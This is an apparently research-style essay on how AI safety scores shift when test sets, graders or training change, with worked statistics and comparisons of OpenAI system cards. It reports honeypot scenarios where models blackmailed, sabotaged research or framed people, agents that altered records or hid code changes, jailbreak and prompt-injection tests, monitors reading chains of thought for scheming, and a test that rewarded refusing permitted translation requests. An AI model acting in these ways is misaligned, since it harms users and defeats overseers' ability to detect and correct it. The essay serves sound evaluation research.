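Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had tuned models to particular benchmarks. They estimated capability separately from benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score and from those for which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, compared with a gap of 0.14 units between o3 and GPT-5, two successive leading models. The 0.12-unit difference wasn't statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.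 The test is also crude, because a company can publish a score without having trained for the benchmark. The result doesn't show that tuning distorted the scale, but it doesn't rule out a distortion of that size either.

The number of reference models is also a limit for safety benchmarks. Habba and colleagues needed about 100 for reliable results on the six leaderboard datasets, where 25 gave unstable errors, but 25 were enough on MMLU. Wang and colleagues had nine, and repeated answers from the same nine can't replace more models. Spagliardi and colleagues, who calibrated their six benchmarks on 19 to 72 models, warn that the item parameters are specific to those models rather than fixed properties of the items.

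None of these trials tested a safety intervention, so none took a model's change after safety training, as estimated by linking two item sets, and compared it with the change on a common set. Most used capability benchmarks. The two that used safety items tested existing models, and neither checked whether the models' training had included prompts like the anchors.

That last condition could matter more than anything the trials measured. Suppose a third of the anchors in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation use role-play, and safety training makes those items one logit easier without changing the model's answers to the rest. With the old difficulties held fixed, the estimated latent score would rise by about 0.33 logits, four times the largest change from leaving a model out of the panel. Because Wang and colleagues built each item from known features, an evaluator could check for this by scoring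 the role-play items separately.

A developer who still has both versions of a model could easily run the missing trial. They would test both versions on both item sets, hide the original model's score on the second set, and predict that score from the link. The error in that prediction is also the error in the estimated effect of the training. Repeating this for many interventions would show whether the errors tend to make training look more effective than it is.

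## Controlled experiments: what happens when the true change is known

Nobody appears to have published that trial, but several experiments cover parts of it. In each one, researchers changed something, such as a model's training data, its instructions or the grader, and then compared scores. They knew what they had changed, but not always how much it affected the model's safety.

### Training on the test and training on something else

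Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and ran them through three *honeypot* tests. These are fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a tempting chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had finished the model's initial training before it published these scenarios, so the model couldn't have read about them. The table shows how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

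| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with good behaviour and reasons for it | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the honeypots the model itself has to act. Yet the advice worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. On the logit scale, both copies that reached 1% gained

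ln(99/1) − ln(78/22) = 4.60 − 1.27 = 3.3

so the honeypots can't tell them apart.

A separate set of automated audits looks for a broader range of misbehaviour, and none of the training data imitated them. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the audits, while the copy trained on advice had the best overall result. In item response theory terms, the honeypot-like data made the honeypots easier (lower difficulty b) without much change in the latent score θ, while the advice raised θ.

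The audits detected an improvement after the advice training, so they were not too insensitive to detect one. However, the advice data were not independent of the honeypots, because the researchers generated the data from principles that seemed relevant to the behaviour they were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The audits are therefore better evidence of a general gain than the honeypots are, even for the advice training.

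Honeypots like these would make bad anchor items. If the training had affected only them, using them to link the test forms would make the training appear to have produced a gain of 3.3 logits, and the other items on a new form would look 3.3 logits harder than they are.

The table also shows that resemblance to the training data is an imperfect guide to which items will shift. Training on tens of millions of tokens of very similar scenarios lowered misbehaviour by only 7 points when the answers didn't explain the model's values. The quality of the advice also had a large effect, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step in writing it, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for its behaviour. An evaluator can reasonably use resemblance to the training data to guess which anchors will shift, but should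 still test the guess on new prompts.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took an earlier stage of a model and trained it on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Every measure in a lighter version of the audits also improved, and the improvement lasted through further training. The 46-point fall in blackmail is larger than the 21-point fall from the advice, but it is smaller in logits, at 2.1 compared with 3.3. Neither comparison is fair, because the two experiments used different starting models and one counted only blackmail.

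Small changes to a test's wording also changed the results. With no change in training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After the document training, models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these scenarios. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that trained on similar scenarios, so later models have the same score despite different training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This comparison is weaker than the one between copies of Sonnet 4, because the two released models differ in more than their safety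 training.

A later study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explored other simulated workplaces and still found agents that altered records or hid changes to code. This doesn't show that the earlier gains were narrow, because the researchers were looking for situations in which agents fail, and that selection made the new scenarios harder. Only running the older models on the same scenarios would show whether the training had helped.

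### Planting a change and looking for it

Unlike Kutasov and colleagues, who couldn't control how widely their training would carry over, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues introduced changes whose scope they chose in advance. They used system prompts to make models more cautious on 196 HarmBench items. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the harm category in which the model was weakest, and some only to items that contained a certain trigger.

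They then checked whether each model's pattern of passes and fails looked normal, using a *person-fit* statistic from educational testing, where it helps to catch cheating. A model that passes hard items should also pass easy ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. The probability that it passes only the easy pair is 0.9⁴, or 66%, while the probability that it passes only the hard pair is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Both patterns score two out of four, but the second is suspicious.

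For a whole test, the analyst estimates θ from the responses, calculates the chance P of passing each item, and adds up the log-likelihood of the actual responses:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of l. A very low l_z means the pattern is improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

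| Where the model was more cautious | Change in θ (logits) | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| On every item | +1.69 (median) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| In its weakest harm category | +0.24 to +0.35 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| On items with the trigger | +0.24 to +0.35 | 29 of 30 (97%) |

The largest changes in the latent score were the hardest to detect from the response pattern. The theory predicts this, because an equal shift on every item looks the same as a rise in θ. The analyst estimates θ from the same responses, so the estimate rises by 1.69 and the pattern looks normal. If only some items become easier, no single θ fits all the items, and l_z falls.

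An instruction that covers every item may not affect every item equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three versions of the instruction. Two of them led to flags in 18% and 20% of the runs that covered every item, and the third in 70%. The third version may have changed some kinds of answer much more than others, but with about ten runs per version, this is only a guess. Even the overall rate of 35% has a 95% interval from about 21% to 53%, if the runs are independent.

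To catch the uniform changes, the researchers compared each model's θ on a 40-item test with its own earlier value. This flagged 84% of the runs with a uniform change, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind. But comparing θ with its earlier value shows only that something changed. The researchers knew the cause was a temporary instruction because they had written it. An outsider would see a gain of 1.69 logits, enough to raise a refusal rate from 70% to 93% if a = 1, and couldn't tell whether it came from a temporary instruction or from successful safety training. If the second test had different items, the outsider also couldn't rule out that the second test was easier.

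The selective changes are more like the running example, where training had an estimated effect of 0.25 logits. A shift of 0.3 logits raises a refusal rate from 70% to 76%, which a developer might report as a modest improvement. The person-fit check flagged most such runs without any earlier data from the same model. It needs only item parameters from other models, and it worked about as well with 100 items as with 196. An evaluator with one model before training and one after can therefore use it, with little extra work, as a warning that a gain is uneven.

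The gain may be real despite the warning, because training that made a model safer in its weakest category could produce the same pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models given system prompts, and they note that the checks might miss a model trained to vary its behaviour.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a way to introduce changes in graded steps. Researchers use system prompts to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimate its position from its responses. Each item has a lower and an upper limit, and the model passes if its tendency lies between them. This suits behaviour such as caution, where a model can have too much as well as too little. In the ordinary logistic model, a higher θ always raises the chance of passing, but an AI model that has become too cautious would start to fail items that require a reasonable answer. One weakness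 of the design is that a prompt may not move the model by the intended amount.

### Changing the grader

Essay graders offer a cleaner test, because an essay doesn't change when someone replaces the grader. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before any data came in. The models included five pairs in which one was a newer version of the other, or at least came from the same company's next generation:

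| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. The largest was 13% of the scale. If a school changed graders between two years, a shift that large would look like a sharp decline in students' writing. The direction of the shift isn't predictable, since the Sonnet graders gave higher scores after one upgrade and much lower scores after the next.

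Graders are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which would not have revealed how harsh they were. The 12 models' correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores spanned 219 points. Adding a constant to all of a grader's scores, or subtracting one, doesn't change the correlation. Asking the same model to grade each essay several times doesn't help, because the average contains the same bias.

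Sunkavalli also tested a simple alarm, which was not part of the original plan. The old and new graders score the same 20 essays, and a paired t-test checks whether the average score has changed. In repeated draws of 20 essays, this detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. If the differences between the two graders' scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5.

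A new grader may also change some items more than others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. They fitted an extended Rasch model, in which the log odds of choosing one rating over the next lower one are

θ − δ − α − τ − μ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, α is the rater's general reluctance to give high ratings, and τ depends on the step of the rating scale. The last term, μ, is the rater's extra reluctance on that question. If every μ were zero, replacing one rater with another would shift all the questions by the same number of logits, and a single constant would correct for it.

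Of the 90 combinations of rater and question, 30 had a μ significantly different from zero. Chance would produce about nine at the 10% level, the loosest one marked. The models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. This is DIF produced by the grader. On a safety benchmark, changing the grader could make a model seem to have improved on some hazards and worsened on others, even though its answers were the same.

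The grader's prompt also affects its scores. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give high ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one step on the rating scale fell by almost half. Changing the grader's instructions therefore requires the same checks as changing the grader.

Even with the same grader and instructions, a comparison can mislead if training changes how the model writes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on five harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation, so they answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter or word. These answers are useless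 to someone planning harm, but Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of them as unsafe.

The problem persisted when the answers made sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also evaluated models trained on ordinary instructions, using both Llama Guard and SORRY-Bench's grader, which checks whether the model complied with the request. The two graders supported different conclusions about the training's effect. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general advice, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,442 responses checked by people, also finds that graders tested on one model's responses become less accurate on other models and on models with added defences.

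### Rescoring old answers with the new grader

If the developer has kept the original model's responses, they can easily remove the effect of a new grader by running it on those responses and using that score as the "before" score.

Suppose a developer uses the same 200 prompts before and after training but changes the grader. The old grader passes 140 of the original model's responses (70%), and the new grader passes 160 of the trained model's responses (80%). When the new grader scores the original model's responses, it passes 152 (76%). Six of the ten points come from the change of grader and the other four from the training. The four-point estimate still has sampling error, but the developer doesn't have to add error for converting one grader's scores to the other's, because the new grader scored both sets of responses.

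Running the old grader on the new responses as well is worthwhile if it is still available. If it gives the trained model 74%, both graders show a four-point gain. If it gives 70%, only the new grader shows a gain, probably because some change in the model's style affects the two graders' scores differently. In that case, people have to label a sample of responses from both versions of the model.

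These labels can correct the scores. Let s be the share of safe responses that the grader passes, f the share of harmful ones that it passes, and q the measured score. Rearranging the formula for a grader's expected score gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that the new grader recognises every safe response (s = 1), and wrongly passes 20% of the original model's harmful responses but 33.3% of the trained model's, because those sound more careful. The corrected rates are

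before: (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 70%
after: (0.80 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 70%

and the remaining four points disappear. Using one error rate for both versions would have missed this, so the labelled sample has to include responses from before and after the training.

Twenty responses are far too few for this check when each one only passes or fails. In the example, if the new grader changed 14 fails to passes and 2 passes to fails, an estimate of the six-point shift from 20 random responses would have a standard error of 6 points. The developer would need about 200 responses to detect the shift as reliably as Sunkavalli's alarm detected the four larger ones. Grading usually costs much less than generating the responses, so it makes sense to rescore all of them.

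If the old responses are gone, the developer can generate new ones with the original model. If the model is gone too, both graders can score responses from other models, which gives a conversion like the one from a reference panel. The old grader may also disappear. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it graded any English ones. A developer should therefore save the responses, the scores and a set of human labels while the original model and grader are still available.

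Researchers can use human labels to convert scores even when the two graders never ran at the same time. Sunkavalli simulated this for the upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 by adjusting each grader to human scores on 100 essays. The false decline of 133 points fell to 0.1 on average, although a single adjustment could be off by about 13 points in either direction. Simple adjustments worked best across the 12 graders, whose unadjusted scores typically differed from the human scores by 191 points. Subtracting a constant reduced this difference to 160 and linear equating reduced it to 154, while equipercentile equating reduced it only to 178 because it fitted the noise in the 100 essays.

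An error of more than 150 points is still large. An adjustment can correct a grader's average without correcting its disagreements with people about particular essays. For one harsh grader and a pass mark of 600, adjustment reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but the adjusted grader wrongly passed 16%. In a safety evaluation, an adjusted grader may be accurate enough to estimate an average over many responses, but not to decide which individual items have changed.

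Rescoring corrects only for a change of grader. If the developer has also moved from form X to form Y, the old responses are still answers to form X, so rescoring them can't produce scores on form Y.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have measured a known safety intervention on deliberately unequal test forms and compared the results with and without linking. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods on different tests but didn't link them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured their planted changes on one set of items.

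Translated tests suggest how large the error could be, because translation changes the test form but not the model. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the difficulty of a translated item differed from that of the English version by an average of 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge, even after correction with anchors. Across both tests, that corresponds to about 22 percentage points per item.

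*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) uses seven AI systems to link METR's old and new task collections. On a logarithmic scale, the new time horizons rise 1.2 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that relation is right, an intervention that doubled a model's time horizon on the old tasks would multiply it by 2.3 on the new ones. No experiment has checked whether a line fitted to unchanged models also fits a model that someone has just trained.

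In the missing experiment, researchers would train several copies of one model: one on neutral data, one on safety data that should help in general, and one on near-duplicates of a particular kind of test item. They would then test the original and every copy on the same large set of items to get the true effects. Finally, they would pretend to know only the original's score on form X and each copy's score on form Y, and check whether linking recovers those effects.

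The logistic model's predictions below assume that the original model refuses 70% of form X, form Y is one logit easier, a = 1 throughout, and there is no sampling error. The narrow training makes a quarter of the items on each form, and a quarter of the anchors, two logits easier.

| Training | True change | Unlinked gain (points) | Linked by the anchors' average shift (logits) | Linked by their median shift (logits) |
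|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| General | 0.5 logits on every item | 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | 2 logits on a quarter of the items | 19 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without linking, even the neutral training appears to work very well. Linking by the average removes the form difference but can't distinguish the general training from the narrow training. Linking by the median does distinguish them, but only because most anchors are stable. The experiment should therefore vary the share of affected anchors and include a case in which more than half shift. It should also include forms that differ in content as well as difficulty, since real benchmark revisions usually change both.

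The experiment needs more than one training run of each kind. If the link's error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, researchers would need about 16 independent runs to estimate its average to within 2 points. They could test the design cheaply with system prompts before paying for training.

Outside evaluators and anyone comparing a new model with one that is no longer available need the experiment most. They have to rely on a link between the test sets, and they currently can't look up how large its error is likely to be after safety training.

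## Published safety reports: what developers do when they replace a test set

Developers often release a model with a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested its safety. A card usually compares the new model with earlier ones, so a series of cards shows how a developer handles a change of test. OpenAI's cards from July 2025 to September 2026 are useful here because the company replaced, revised or dropped several tests in that time. Other developers may work differently.

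### An easy test set and its harder replacement

By mid-2025, OpenAI's models were passing nearly all of its standard tests for disallowed content, meaning material its policies forbid. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, of long conversations that resemble real use. On both sets, a language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that don't break the policy. OpenAI planned to stop publishing scores from the old set, but for a while it published both.

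This overlap makes it possible to link the two sets. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published in August, gives scores on both sets for four models. Three categories have the same name in both:

| Category (standard → Production) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 100% → 81.7% | 100% → 74.4% | 100% → 84.5% | 100% → 63.3% |
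| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100% → 69.2% | 98.3% → 65.6% | 99.1% → 65.8% | 98.3% → 57.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% → 96.7% | 97.1% → 86.6% | 99.0% → 86.2% | 100% → 93.9% |

On the new set, gpt-oss-120b scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o for violent wrongdoing. If GPT-4o had been scored only on the old set, a reader might have compared its 100% there with gpt-oss-120b's 81.7% on the new set and concluded that the newer model was 18 points less safe.

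The simplest way to link the two sets is to subtract the four models' average drop from a model's old score. ChatGPT agent, the model in the July card, is a test case for this method because it has scores on both sets and isn't one of the four. It scored 100% on the old set in all three categories.

| Category | Average drop (points) | Predicted score for ChatGPT agent | 95% margin (points) | Actual score |
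|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24 | 76% | ±34 | 93% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 34 | 66% | ±16 | 83% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8 | 92% | ±15 | 85% |

The link is off by 17 points in two of the three categories, more than the gain in the running example. The margins are wide because four models give little information about a fifth. OpenAI may also have adjusted the set or its grader between the two cards, which would add to the error.

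More models would narrow the margins but wouldn't solve the ceiling problem. All four models scored 100% for violent wrongdoing on the old set, but between 63% and 85% on the new one, so the old scores can't be used to predict which model will do better on the new set. Linear equating fails here because the standard deviation of the old scores is zero. The formula converts every Production score to 100% on the old set, and in the other direction it divides by zero.

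Scores just below the ceiling aren't much better. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category has, but scores of 99.1% and 98.3% for non-violent wrongdoing would fit one and two failures in about 116 prompts. The difference between one failure and two is 0.7 on the logit scale, so a single answer could move the link by more than the entire effect at issue in the running example.

The two sets differ in format as well as difficulty. The Production conversations have many turns, and a model that refuses a blunt request may still comply after a long exchange. Equating can't correct for that difference, so OpenAI had good reason to present the new set as a new test rather than convert its scores to the old scale.

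### The same two models, sixteen days apart

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3, 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 27) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 12) both compare the August and October versions. Both include a test based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark that wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks.

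| Card | August version | October version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 (average of four categories) | 94.7% | 96.9% | 2.2 |
| November 12 (one overall score) | 68.3% | 85.0% | 16.7 |

By each card's scores, the update made the model safer. But comparing the August version's score from the first card with the October version's score from the second would make the model seem almost ten points less safe after the update.

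The August version's lowest score in the first card's four categories was 92.6%, so no weighting of the categories could give 68.3%. The test must have changed in some other way. OpenAI calls the November test "an adaptation" of StrongReject but doesn't explain how it differs from the October one. The base prompts, the jailbreaks, the grader or some combination of them may have changed.

Subtracting a constant wouldn't make scores on these two tests comparable either, because the August version scores 26 points lower on the second test and the October version only 12 points lower. The drops are closer on the logit scale, at 2.1 and 1.7, as one would expect if the second test differs mainly in being harder.

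Some Production Benchmarks scores also changed between the two cards. For conversations that show an intent to self-harm, the update raised the score from 87.4% to 93.3% in the October card, but both versions score 89.3% in the November card. On emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, the August version's score rose from 50.7% to 68.8% between the cards, although nobody had retrained it. OpenAI had warned in October that this test was new and might evolve.

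### Rerunning earlier models on the new test

In March 2026, OpenAI replaced the StrongReject test with one in which attackers probe the model over several turns and adapt to its answers (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). OpenAI also ran two earlier models, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, on the new test. It found a large improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 and a smaller one from 5.2 to 5.4.

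This is the single-group design from the theory of linking, and it is the best way to replace a test. A reader can compare the three models without knowing how much harder the new test is, but can't extend the comparison to models that took only the old test. GPT-5 Thinking scored 97.4% on the November version of StrongReject and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 96.7%, but this small gap doesn't show how GPT-5 Thinking would do against an adaptive attacker. GPT-5.1 Thinking took both tests, but results from one model don't show how much the difference between scores on the two tests varies across models.

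The scoring also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the new test reports a worst-case score, in which the model succeeds only if it resists all *n* of the attacker's attempts. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the number of attempts is the same.

Rerunning the old models also doesn't help if the new prompts were chosen because the old models failed them. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10% of a large pool of prompts, but share only half of those failures. If a developer builds a test from the prompts the first model failed, the first model will score 0% and the second 50%. The gap comes entirely from the selection, and a test built from the second model's failures would reverse it.

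OpenAI discloses that it built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly. For the September 2026 Astra card, it assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks from attackers it had instructed to defeat earlier models, and said it therefore expected lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's high scores on this set show that it resists those attacks, but its lead over the older models probably overstates the general improvement.

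This problem affects the adaptive attackers less because they can search for each model's own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models against them. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training, so this result is stronger evidence of a general gain than the result on the fixed set.

### Testing on data like the training data

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The March card has two tests of resistance to these attacks. OpenAI says both are splits of data it used for training, so they don't show how well a model will resist new kinds of attack.

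| Where the attack appears | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services such as email | 78.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Results of function calls | 100% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

All three models took the same tests, so a change of test set doesn't explain the differences between their scores. But the same items may not measure the same thing in each model. If only the newer models trained on attacks like those in the test, the 20-point gain on connected services combines general improvement with practice on this type of attack. OpenAI doesn't say which models trained on such attacks, so readers can't separate the two.

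The September card describes a better design, in which half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. If the two halves are equally difficult, the difference between a model's scores on them can show how much it benefited from having trained on similar prompts. Testing an older model that trained on neither attacker's prompts could show whether the halves are equally difficult.

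By September, recent models had saturated the prompt injection tests from the earlier cards, and OpenAI retired those tests in favour of automated attacks it had introduced with GPT-5.6. On the indirect attacks, the defending model's success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so these tests are already nearly saturated too.

### Scores that move after publication

OpenAI usually reruns earlier models for each new card, so readers can directly check how stable the tests are. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both appear in two OpenAI cards, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026). The August card lists later updates of GPT-5.5 Instant separately, so the figures below appear to be for the original release.

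| Category (May → August) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Shift (points) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.5% → 90.1% | −2.4 | 93.4% → 91.3% | −2.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 92.7% → 93.4% | +0.7 | 95.7% → 95.7% | 0 |
| Self-harm | 88.4% → 84.6% | −3.8 | 87.8% → 84.4% | −3.4 |
| Sexual content | 85.7% → 88.8% | +3.1 | 80.6% → 83.6% | +3.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% → 87.2% | +2.7 | 81.0% → 82.9% | +1.9 |
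| Extremism | 100% → 94.3% | −5.7 | 94.3% → 92.5% | −1.8 |
| Gore | 86.7% → 81.2% | −5.5 | 70.3% → 60.4% | −9.9 |
| Hate | 90.4% → 100% | +9.6 | 82.7% → 100% | +17.3 |

In the first five categories, the two models' scores shifted by almost the same amount, so GPT-5.3's shift could have been used to predict GPT-5.5's August score to within a point. This is encouraging for linking, but it is an easy case because the two models are close relatives and the test seems to have changed only a little. In the last three categories, the same prediction would have been wrong by 4 to 8 points.

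Comparing scores from different cards can reverse which model appears better, as it does for the hate category. In the August card, where both models were given the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2%, 1.8 points below GPT-5.5 Instant. Comparing that 98.2% with GPT-5.5 Instant's 82.7% from the May card would instead suggest a gain of more than 15 points.

An earlier scoring problem may explain part of the change. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives that model a hate score of 86.8% and attributes the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. The test would have credited a model for refusing these legitimate requests. If OpenAI corrected this before August, hate scores would have risen most for the models that translated such text most often. To correct the comparison, OpenAI would have to rescore every model in the table, since the older models may have answered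 the same requests differently.

The same card also revises older results. In the March card, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.3% on hate, behind GPT-5.2 Thinking at 97.9%. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.4 still has 94.3%, but GPT-5.2 has dropped to 92.7%, which puts the newer model ahead. According to the March card, scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. The drop could therefore come from a change in the model, the test or both.

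By August, OpenAI was giving a stronger warning that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It repeated this in September. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi complains that so many measurements are incompatible with past cards that it is often hard to tell whether a score is good. OpenAI's warning is accurate, and the tables do include some earlier models for comparison. But each table covers only a few generations, so nobody can use the cards to follow safety over several years.

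OpenAI has not always rescored older models after changing a test. When it rewrote its version of HealthBench, a test of health advice, it recomputed the earlier models' scores for the May card. In the July 2025 card, it had made the grader of a multilingual test stricter but left an older model's scores unadjusted, noting that they would be around 3% lower in each language under the new grader. The note helps, but readers can't tell from a single number whether the new grader is equally strict with both models' answers.

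### When a fall in the score may come from the grader

OpenAI also tests whether a second model, called a *monitor*, can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor's verdict counts as right if it matches a grader's decision about what happened. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it does not flag.

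In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 was harder to monitor than GPT-5 overall, but that monitoring had improved substantially on tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working on a task might deceive its users or sabotage the work. In a revised section published on April 24, OpenAI instead listed agentic misalignment as one of two areas where monitoring had become substantially worse. Results for impossible tasks also reversed, from a decline to an improvement. OpenAI mentions a statistical filter in the revision but not in the original, and doesn't say whether the filter caused the reversals.

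OpenAI then read samples from the two areas with large declines and concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader. In the Memory test, for example, the researchers add information that might influence the model's answer, and the monitor has to detect whether it did. GPT-5.4 often discussed the information in its reasoning, and the monitor flagged this. But the effect on the final answer was subtle, so the grader found none and the monitor's flag counted as a false alarm.

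Suppose, for example, that the monitor catches 90% of positive cases and correctly clears 90 of 100 negative ones, for a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose that in 30 of those 90 cleared cases, a new model starts to mention the added information without clearly changing its answer. The monitor flags these cases, but the grader still labels them negative. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, even though the new model's reasoning is no harder to read than the old one's.

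OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the samples. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that the model sometimes exaggerates its use of the information. People could settle the question by labeling samples from both models without knowing which model produced each one, as in the grader experiments.

Looking for grading errors only after a bad result can also push average scores up, because developers correct the errors that lower scores and leave the ones that raise them. In September, OpenAI at least partly avoided this by also examining several tests on which Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that some of the apparent gains, including those on a test of whether models ask for consent, weren't meaningful either.

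After the April review, OpenAI decided to leave the Memory test and one agentic misalignment test, Anti-Scheming, out of future cards until it had better versions. Dropping tests that don't work is reasonable, but later averages over the suite can be compared with GPT-5.4's only if the earlier averages are recalculated without those tests. The monitor also changed, from GPT-5 Thinking in April to GPT-5.6 Sol in September, so the same reasoning may get different scores even on the remaining tests.

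### Conversations that depend on the model

Some of OpenAI's newer tests have no fixed prompts. In its *dynamic* tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user talks with the model, and each of the user's messages depends on the model's last reply. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but two models never get quite the same test. For example, a model that calms the simulated user early may get easier messages later. Even if the scenario and simulator stay the same, the individual messages can't serve as anchors.

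Dynamic tests may be especially sensitive to revision. Between the May and August cards, GPT-5.3 Instant's score on the dynamic self-harm test fell from 92.4% to 81.6%, and GPT-5.5 Instant's fell from 91.3% to 83.9%, which reversed their ranking. OpenAI didn't report any change to this test's simulator, scenarios or grader.

In August, OpenAI found a statistically significant decline on this test, from 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with real users. Evidence from outside the test set is valuable, but bad responses are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI had noted in its GPT-5.1 card that this rarity gave its early online measurements wide error bars. Seeing no increase is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

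Developers can also start from real conversations. For the September card, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept everything up to the final turn, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra continue from there. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. Because both models started from identical situations, a change of test set is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the difference of 39 is at least 3.8 standard errors if the tasks are independent.

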